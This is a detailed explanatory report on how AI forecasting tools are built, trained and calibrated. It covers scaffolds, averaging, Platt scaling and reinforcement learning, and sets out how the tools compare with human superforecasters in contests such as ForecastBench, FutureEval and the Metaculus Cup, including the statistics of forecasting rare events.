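Important facts can get buried in a long search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests a tool in which the model keeps a short record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and updates it after every search. Murphy ran the tool with and without this record on the same 400 questions and scored it from 0 to 100, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50. The record added 3.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. It made no clear difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so a design that helps one model may not help another.

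Bad search results can also make a good forecasting model wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a market on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11, 2025. A language model with web access wrote a summary saying that the ceasefire had broken. The forecasting model relied on that summary and gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

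### Splitting the question

FutureSearch's tool assumed that all four of its obstacles must be overcome: finding products that work, getting them to market in time, persuading people to use them and measuring the result.

If a question is split into four independent steps, each with an even chance of success, all four would succeed 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. But the steps are rarely independent. A product good enough to pass the first step would probably also be easier to get approved and to sell. If success at the first step raised the chance of each later step to 70%, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.5 × 0.7³ ≈ 17%. A tool that multiplies its sub-forecasts without adjusting for this dependence will be too pessimistic about new technology.

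It can also leave out the most important step. The explanation described the goal as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", but didn't make clear whether the 7% allowed for such acceleration. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI greatly speeds up medical research, and that this would raise the chance of success from 5% to 40%. The overall forecast should then be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

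### Combining several forecasts

The same tool often gives different answers to the same question. On one question in Murphy's tests, five runs all started at 50% and then diverged, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as their searches found different evidence.

Averaging the runs helps because the average forecast's Brier score (lower is better) is below the runs' average score by exactly the variance of their forecasts. If two runs give 20% and 60% and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, which averages 0.40, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36.

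Alur and colleagues found this simple average hard to improve on. When they had a language model read all the forecasts and pick a final number, it did substantially worse because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor model that looked for points where the runs disagreed and searched for facts that could settle them. Murphy tried a version of this and found it less accurate than the plain average, so the value of a supervisor is still uncertain.

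The benefit of averaging also depends on the runs making different mistakes. If each run's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two runs have correlation r, then the error of the average of n runs has variance:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the error in a single run has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors of different runs are unrelated, averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to 4.5 points. If the correlation between the errors of any two runs is 0.5, averaging five runs reduces it only to 7.7 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 7.1.

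The same formula explains why agreement on the cold question isn't evidence that the answer is true. The two tools probably rely on models trained on much of the same text, so their errors are likely to correlate with each other and with the human superforecaster's. If the published research underestimates what a well-funded project can do, all three forecasts would be wrong and still agree just as closely.

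Even when the outcome is known in 2040, the two forecasts will have similar Brier scores. If infections halve, FutureSearch's 7% will score 0.865 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.832. If they don't, the scores will be 0.005 and 0.008. Only many forecasts of this kind could show whether the tools are well calibrated at such low probabilities.

### Recalibrating and explaining the answer

Alur and colleagues report that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. For example, a model may estimate 60% when the true chance of an event is 85%. They suspect the cause is training on people's ratings of the model's answers, which may reward caution.

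Many makers correct for this with Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds of a finished forecast. If p is the tool's probability and p′ is the corrected one, then:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Developers choose the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on questions that have already resolved. A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and b shifts them all up or down. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, 20% becomes 11%, and 50% doesn't change.

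When Metaculus tested the method on bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The test compared the same forecasts before and after correction, so the correction must have caused the gain. The gain may not last, however. Murphy found no clear overall benefit with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Levy found that when DeepSeek R1 gave events a 60 to 70% chance, only about half of them happened, so pushing those forecasts further from 50% would have made them worse. Each new model therefore needs its own correction.

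For low probabilities, the correction can matter more than the research. With a = 1.5, a 7% forecast becomes 2%. The hospital group that buys protection against any attack more than 5% likely would buy it at 7% but not at 2%. Developers can fit a and b only to questions that have resolved, and nobody knows whether a correction learned from events a few weeks away works for forecasts about 2040.

Finally, the tool writes up its reasons. In Alexander's trial it also suggested follow-up questions, such as the chance of a 25% fall by 2035, or which of nasal sprays, vaccines or air cleaning was most likely to have an effect. Written reasons let a reader who disagrees with one step see how much depends on it. But in a tool like Alur and colleagues', the agents write their reasons before Platt scaling makes the final adjustment to the forecast, so a reader may see an argument for 20% beside a forecast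 of 11%.

### Training on resolved questions

The methods described so far can use an existing general-purpose language model. Developers can also train a model to forecast through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the reasoning behind its better attempts more likely. Resolved questions suit this method because a scoring rule can grade every attempt automatically.

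The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a model gives 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for an event that then happened. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the attempts receive rewards of −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the last two attempts, which scored above the average, and less likely to reason as it did in the first two.

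If the true chance was only 20%, training has rewarded the wrong attempts. The Brier score favours honest forecasts on average, but a single outcome is a very noisy training signal. Levy measured the effect with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He trained a small model in two ways. The first rewarded it for coming close to the true answer. The second rewarded it for coming close to a randomly drawn value of either 0 or 100, with the true answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. The first method reached about 75% correct answers. The second averaged about 65%, below the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for using the right format.

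Levy therefore trained his models on prices from the prediction market Polymarket, treating each price as the true probability. The models, with at most 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), came closer to those prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But few markets cover technologies that don't exist yet, and a model trained to copy prices will also copy the traders' mistakes.

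Other researchers have successfully trained models on outcomes by using far more questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, trained this way, that matched or beat the accuracy of the leading models of the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., December 2025) shows how to produce the questions automatically. The process started with about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions from each, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and another removed those that were vague or that the article didn't answer. More than 40% of the selected questions gave away their own answer, so the second model rewrote or dropped them. About 52,000 questions remained.

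The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has to name an answer and state its probability q of being right. Its reward is:

- 2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct
- −q² if it is wrong

The Brier part of this reward is highest on average when the model reports its actual confidence. Chandak and colleagues added the other part, a bonus of 1 for any correct answer, because a model trained on the Brier part alone often didn't guess. On hard questions, a correct guess made with 5% confidence scored less than 0.1, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the bonus, it did so about 4% of the time.

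OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters, but it had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times larger. Its forecasts about events as far off as 2028 also contradicted one another less often, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, nobody had yet tested whether OpenForecaster's skill carries over to tournaments against experts.

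In 2025 Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed that the standard form of GRPO can make forecasts overconfident because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. Suppose the model's attempts cluster around the correct probability, 10%. When the event happens, the attempts' scores differ about nine times as much as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels that difference, so the rare cases in which the event happens lose most of their influence on training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, and its formula implies that training would pull the forecasts in this example towards about 1%. In the paper's tests, leaving out the division, as Chandak and colleagues had already done, gave better probabilities with no significant change in how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.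 In October 2026 Levy added a note to his thesis saying that his own experiments had this fault, which weakens his case against training on outcomes.

Ye and colleagues also trained their model to search for articles, whereas OpenForecaster's training supplied them. The model forecast each of 1,028 resolved questions as of several past dates, using only news from before each date. Its Brier score on later questions fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score is for questions with several possible answers, and spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. The same base model scored 0.671 with Murphy's scaffold and 0.765 with OpenForecaster's training. The margins of error are wide, but the comparison was controlled, with the same base model and questions throughout.

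When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better. Articles that the trained model had found improved the scores of every model that read them, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from judging the evidence better.

The choice of scoring rule makes a fairly small difference. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five scoring rules and kept everything else the same. Training with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. The model trained with the logarithmic score was better calibrated, but the main comparison used only one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the difference.

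The choice of scoring rule could matter more for rare disasters. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, so the logarithmic rule penalizes the second forecaster much more than the first. Turtel and colleagues' questions came from ordinary news and looked 7 to 90 days ahead, so they don't show which rule would produce the best forecasts of catastrophes.

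News is also a poor source of training questions about technology. Chandak and colleagues point out that newspapers often report scientific breakthroughs late, so earlier articles may already contain the answer. A model can then learn to find the answer in those articles instead of forecasting it.

### What makes one tool better than another

Metaculus's own bots provide the cleanest test of how much the language model matters, because they all use the same prompt. Metaculus ran 65 of them in spring 2026. Eight pairs of bots used the same model but differed in how much it reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. The largest published gap was for GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 points per question with more reasoning and 4.6 with less.

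These are peer scores, which compare a forecaster with others on the same question. On a yes-or-no question, a 10-point lead means giving about 10% more probability to what happened, such as 66% instead of 60%.

In early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus concluded that the model was the most important factor and that prompts and scaffolds added only marginal gains. One of Metaculus's single-prompt bots had just won the tournament. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a leading model, and scaffolds began to make more of a difference to how the bots ranked. The best simple bot came 14th that season and 18th the next.

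The top five scaffolded bots in autumn 2025 beat a bot with the same model and no scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus equated a good scaffold with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The comparison controlled for the model, but Metaculus picked the five bots because they had finished at the top, so some of their lead was probably luck and a typical scaffold adds less than nine months' progress.

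Most other advice on building these tools rests on surveys, which can show only that makers who did something tended to score higher or lower. The correlations changed a great deal between two seasons:

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping very high and very low forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
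| Using more sources of research | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

In its spring survey of bot makers, Metaculus tested 33 practices and found no statistically significant link with performance after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, +0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Makers responded for only 48 of the 180 bots on the leaderboard, and 30 of those 48 had won prizes, so the survey provides little evidence about why bots fail.

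A survey can make a helpful method look harmful. In spring 2026, makers who combined several forecasts scored slightly worse than those who didn't, although averaging runs of the same tool improved accuracy in Murphy's direct tests. The makers who combined forecasts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The same caution applies to the correlation of −0.30 between pushing forecasts away from 50% and score, though Murphy also found no clear gain from Platt scaling on a newer model.

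Metaculus has also run controlled tests of search services. In spring 2026, eleven of its bots used the same model but searched in different ways. The two best averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliability may matter more than the choice of search method. One bot maker lost 80 points on a single question because his bot mixed up the units, and about 150 more because it missed ten questions.

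### People with an AI assistant

A person can also make the final forecast with help from an AI assistant. Metaculus cites an early randomised study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which 991 people answered forecasting questions. Those who could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of 2023, were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts.

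The study tested two versions of the assistant. One followed the methods of superforecasters, while the researchers designed the other to be overconfident and to tend to ignore base rates. Both versions helped, so some of the benefit may have come from simply discussing the question. Imperfect tools may therefore still be useful, but users may not notice when a tool is bad. Each person answered only six questions, and one question had an outsized effect on the results.

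Later work has mostly combined finished forecasts. Alur and colleagues tested their tool on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. It was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the tool added something the traders had missed. Murphy's tool also became substantially more accurate on market questions when he gave it the market price.

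Neither result shows what happens when a person reads a tool's forecast and then decides whether to change it. In 2023 the assistant was meant to improve the person's judgement. The best tools now rival the best human forecasters on short-term questions, so most people who change a tool's forecast will probably make it worse, unless they have information the tool could not find.

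## Live contests against the best human forecasters

Most of the evidence that AI forecasting tools rival the best human forecasters comes from three public contests: ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup. In all three, people and AI systems forecast events that had not happened yet, so the answers could not have been in any system's training data. The organisers chose different human opponents, questions and scoring methods, and the debate over whether AI has caught up is largely about those choices.

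### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *ForecastBench* that tests built from old questions go out of date because newer models have often seen the answers. A program therefore collects new questions every night, and the organisers issue a fresh set every two weeks.

Each set now contains 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the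 end of September 2025.

The human forecasts in the contest date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions from a single set. They clearly beat the best language models of the time, which were about as accurate as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience.

Today's systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters had, so a raw Brier score would favour whoever got the easier set. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, according to the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The superforecasters' Brier score on them was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, which gives the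 superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well everyone did on them. This requires a chain of comparisons, in which the superforecasters shared questions with the models of mid-2024, those models shared later questions with newer models, and so on to the present. Each link adds some error. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, which would make recent questions look harder than they are. This is presumably why the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training data ends.

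In October 2025 the superforecasters still led the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). By January 2026 the gap to the best AI systems was 0.017, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that it would close in November.

The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the British company Cassi AI, and its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

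The lack of a statistically significant difference in these results doesn't show that there is none. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, and a p-value of 0.14 would be unsurprising if they remained slightly better. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above them, the first time any AI had done so.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It had apparently published no results by early December, so every ForecastBench comparison still uses human forecasts from July 2024.

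### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each comparison. Its FutureEval tournaments compare bots with Pro Forecasters, the top human forecasters whom it selects and pays. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of them, chosen at random. Metaculus used the other 198 to pick the ten best bots, so that it would not choose bots that had merely been lucky on the 99 questions used for the comparison. It then combined each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the two teams.

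The head-to-head score on a question depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. For example, if the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 75%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22.

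The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose the bots give an event a 1% chance and the Pros give it 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the bots gain 4 points. If it does, they lose 161, enough to cancel the gains from 39 such questions.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval: −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval: −18.8 to 1 |
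| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval: −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval: −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval: −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The bots would score −20.03 if they gave a 57% probability to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%, and −0.26 if they gave 69.8%. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, as Wilson notes, and so is the improvement since spring.

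Over the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear progress against the Pros. Almost all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026, when Metaculus held no Pro comparison, so nobody knows how sudden it was. The improvement was faster than Metaculus expected. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027 (Metaculus (2026), *Metaculus Launches FutureEval*).

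The 95% interval also shrank by more than half between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of questions hardly changed. The bots' forecasts had therefore moved much closer to the Pros' on individual questions, and their average didn't improve just because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

In the spring contest, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were few questions of each type. Metaculus's system also rejects the worst numerical forecasts, so bots avoid the penalty for them.

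The parity result applies to a team of ten leading bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A customer who buys a forecast from one company gets something closer to a single bot's forecast than a team's.

People look stronger against the bots when everyone competes individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. However, individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, and each Pro's forecast was partly the work of a team, because the Pros had three days per question to see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

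### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. The summer questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius would infect at least five people who had not been passengers.

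The winner was Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win suggests that good tools have become easy to build or that luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and probably both. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, lists bots in first, fourth and fifth place as of August 20, so the order below first place changed in about two weeks. Preseen's tool, third in the spring Cup, finished outside the top five in summer.

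The scoring also rewards persistence. Entrants earn the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest, which favours those who forecast on every question and keep their forecasts up to date, as bots easily do and most people don't. Metaculus's synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026*, reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

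Persistence is useful to anyone who needs a forecast kept current, but it is weak evidence of good judgement. The people who enter the Cup also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and might be expected to make more of such results, compares them to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

### The dispute over parity

Many of the people arguing about these results sell forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies. Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch sell AI forecasts, as does Cassi, which has paying institutional customers according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. In the same post, Scott Alexander acknowledges that he is more likely to write about companies that give him free access. Metaculus has an interest in both human and AI forecasting, since it offers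 clients the services of its Pro Forecasters and has an AI tool called Autocast, which its director of product demonstrated to the writer Richard Hanania (Hanania, *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*).

Eight days after the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity, Good Judgment replied with *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint was that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single round two years earlier. The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and it admits that its statistical method for comparing the two becomes less reliable over time.

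FutureEval best answers this complaint, because its Pros and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus to support its case, saying that Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of most results published by July, but the margin had almost disappeared in the spring results, which Metaculus released less than six weeks later.

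A new superforecaster round on ForecastBench would replace the old human baseline, but unless the organisers forbid AI use, it would partly measure how well people forecast with AI assistance. According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their analysis.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. About eight people forecast on each question, whereas a basic Good Judgment contract uses at least sixteen, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. Tetlock's research found that teams outperform individuals, so the superforecasters on ForecastBench probably performed below their best. The FutureEval Pros worked under conditions closer to those Good Judgment recommends, but the bots still matched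 them.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 report made the opposite objection, that ForecastBench compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This matters less now that the leading entries also combine forecasts. In January, xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from one model, and Cassi's used several models. Averaging eight runs of one model still helps less than averaging the forecasts of eight people.

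The number of entries gives AI another advantage. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that with enough attempts, one system would eventually beat the human score by chance. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one did by mid-April. By July, 17 entries ranked above them, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

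### What the market questions measure

The institute considers Cassi's lead on market questions significant because these questions often require judgement about new, one-off events. Good Judgment replied with two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both resemble dataset questions, since a forecaster could sensibly start with sports and climate databases.

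A more serious problem is that the forecasters could see the market price. ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the price from ten days before forecasts are due. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that several models were copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying a market price is hard to distinguish from using it sensibly as evidence. A good forecaster who can see the price should take it into account, and the superforecasters did. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's January system made its own forecast first, then had a language model review that forecast if it was far from the market price. This step improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half the gap at the time between the best AI systems and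 superforecasters.

Dominus compared the 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because, with so many entries, some would look good by luck alone.

Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.022) and the superforecasters (−0.017). Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people had already singled them out. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, since they have been the official human comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out for doing so well on largely the same questions.

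The test was also stricter than the headline finding suggests. Dominus writes that no entry beat the price "it was shown", but the adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. It is a fair benchmark for systems that can search the web, since they could look it up, but a few entries might have beaten the older price.

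Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the leading language models added almost no information to a market price, and newer models did no better. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. That comparison relies on a small number of human forecasts, and the models tested are not finished tools such as Cassi's.

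The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did only as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' extra confidence improved their Brier score very little, since a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.006 instead of 0. The Fed sets rates about eight times a year, so the comparison covers little more than a dozen decisions.

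For new technologies, it matters more how well the tools do without a market price to consult. ForecastBench has tested its own simple entries with and without one. Dominus converts their results to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. With the market price, the models scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting that price unchanged. Without it, they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%.

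Those models had only basic prompts and no access to news, so a finished tool would do much better. But the result shows that a good score on market questions can depend heavily on the traders' forecasts, which a tool won't have for a technology that no market covers.

### The argument from irreducible error

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Live contests could test this prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that these events have a high irreducible error, meaning uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already close to the limit this sets on accuracy.

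The Brier score shows what such a limit would mean. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster can reduce only the second term. For an event with a true chance of 30%, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast that is off by five percentage points has an expected score of 0.2125. If human teams usually came that close, even a perfect AI could improve on their score by only about 1%.

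So far the contests fit the prediction. The bots improved quickly and then caught up with the Pros, and no contest has shown an AI system clearly ahead of a strong human team. But systems that were about to overtake the Pros would have produced the same scores. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten already described AI as equal to or better than top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. If the score stays near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving, the case for a limit will be much stronger.

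There are also signs that forecasters haven't reached the limit of achievable accuracy. Combining Alur and colleagues' tool with market prices improved on the prices alone, so traders had not already removed all the avoidable error.

The limit also depends on what a forecaster can find out. De Neufville reports that, for one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's tool read election results in Amharic from documents on the website of Ethiopia's election board. Anyone could have done this in principle, but few human teams would have had the time or the language skills. A tool that does this kind of work can reduce some apparently irreducible error. Other uncertainty may remain no matter how much a forecaster reads, especially when an outcome depends on a decision that a leader has yet to make.

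The headline results combine geopolitics with petrol prices, sport and company news, so none of them directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. A proper test would compare AI systems with human teams on geopolitical questions alone, for long enough to detect a modest difference.

### What the contests leave out

The results so far mostly concern forecasts of events a few weeks or months ahead. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. Two typical examples given by Metaculus are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. A forecaster can answer such questions about technology companies well without knowing whether a new technology will work or how it will affect the balance of power between rival states.

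For each dataset question in ForecastBench, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts will resolve in mid-2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034, when today's tools will be long obsolete. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead. Mantic sells AI forecasts, so he has no obvious reason to favor humans, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check his claim.

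The market questions include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In the original design that Karger and colleagues describe, the organisers score a forecast on an unresolved market question by its distance from the latest crowd forecast. Until the deadline, a system that shared the crowd's mistake about Mars would therefore score better than someone who correctly saw a breakthrough coming.

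A contest on rare events can easily reward the forecaster who underestimates them. Suppose 99 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly gives each disaster 1%, and another gives each 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case the second forecaster wins by 0.9 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, more than three times the summer gap between Pros and bots. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but most of these are probably questions whose outcomes are nearly settled, rather than questions about possible disasters.

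Contest entrants receive questions that are already written, so the results don't show whether a tool can suggest the questions a government most needs to ask. With an unprecedented technology, someone must first work out which developments matter and how an outsider could check them. Good Judgment says that in its trials, language models proposed questions that relied on nonexistent data or didn't make clear what would count as a yes. Good Judgment also sells question writing, and the contests provide no evidence for or against its claim.

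Questions about AI come closest to a live test of forecasting on new technology, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Some longer tests are planned. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest that will open early in 2027, with roughly 35 questions that will resolve by the end of that year. AI systems can compete for the prizes, and Metaculus will publish its own AI forecast on every question. This would extend the comparison between people and AI from about four months to almost a year.

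## What past results can prove

A contest of about 35 questions, like the one Metaculus will score in 2027, can expose a very poor forecaster but can't settle whether the right forecast for a disaster is 1% or 5%. Suppose all 35 questions concerned unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 5%. One tool correctly gives 5% every time, and another gives 1%. The second tool has a 47% chance of getting the better Brier score, because it scores better whenever no more than one disaster happens.

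The two forecasts can lead to opposite decisions. A $1 million precaution against a $50 million loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 2%. Anyone who believed the second tool would skip the precaution and face an expected loss of $2.5 million.

### How many questions a rare event needs

The expected penalty for forecasting p when the true chance is q is (p − q)². For the tool that gives 1% when the true chance is 5%, the expected penalty is (0.01 − 0.05)² = 0.0016 per question.

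Luck can easily hide a penalty this small. When a disaster happens, the 5% forecast scores 0.9025 and the 1% forecast scores 0.9801, so the better tool, which forecast 5%, gains 0.0776. When nothing happens, it loses 0.0024. Its average gain is 0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016, as before. But the standard deviation of the gain is (0.0776 + 0.0024) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.01744, about eleven times the average.

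Over n independent questions, the average gain has a standard error of 0.01744/√n. Researchers usually look for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which two equally good forecasters would reach by chance only 5% of the time. Setting 0.0016 equal to 1.96 × 0.01744/√n gives n ≈ 456. The same steps work for any pair of numbers:

n = 1.96² × 4q(1 − q)/(p − q)²

| True chance | Mistaken forecast | Expected penalty | Questions needed |
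|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | about 380 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.01 | about 250 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | about 460 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | about 1,900 |

The 460 questions in the third row would include about 23 disasters, and no government can wait for that many to find out which tool to trust.

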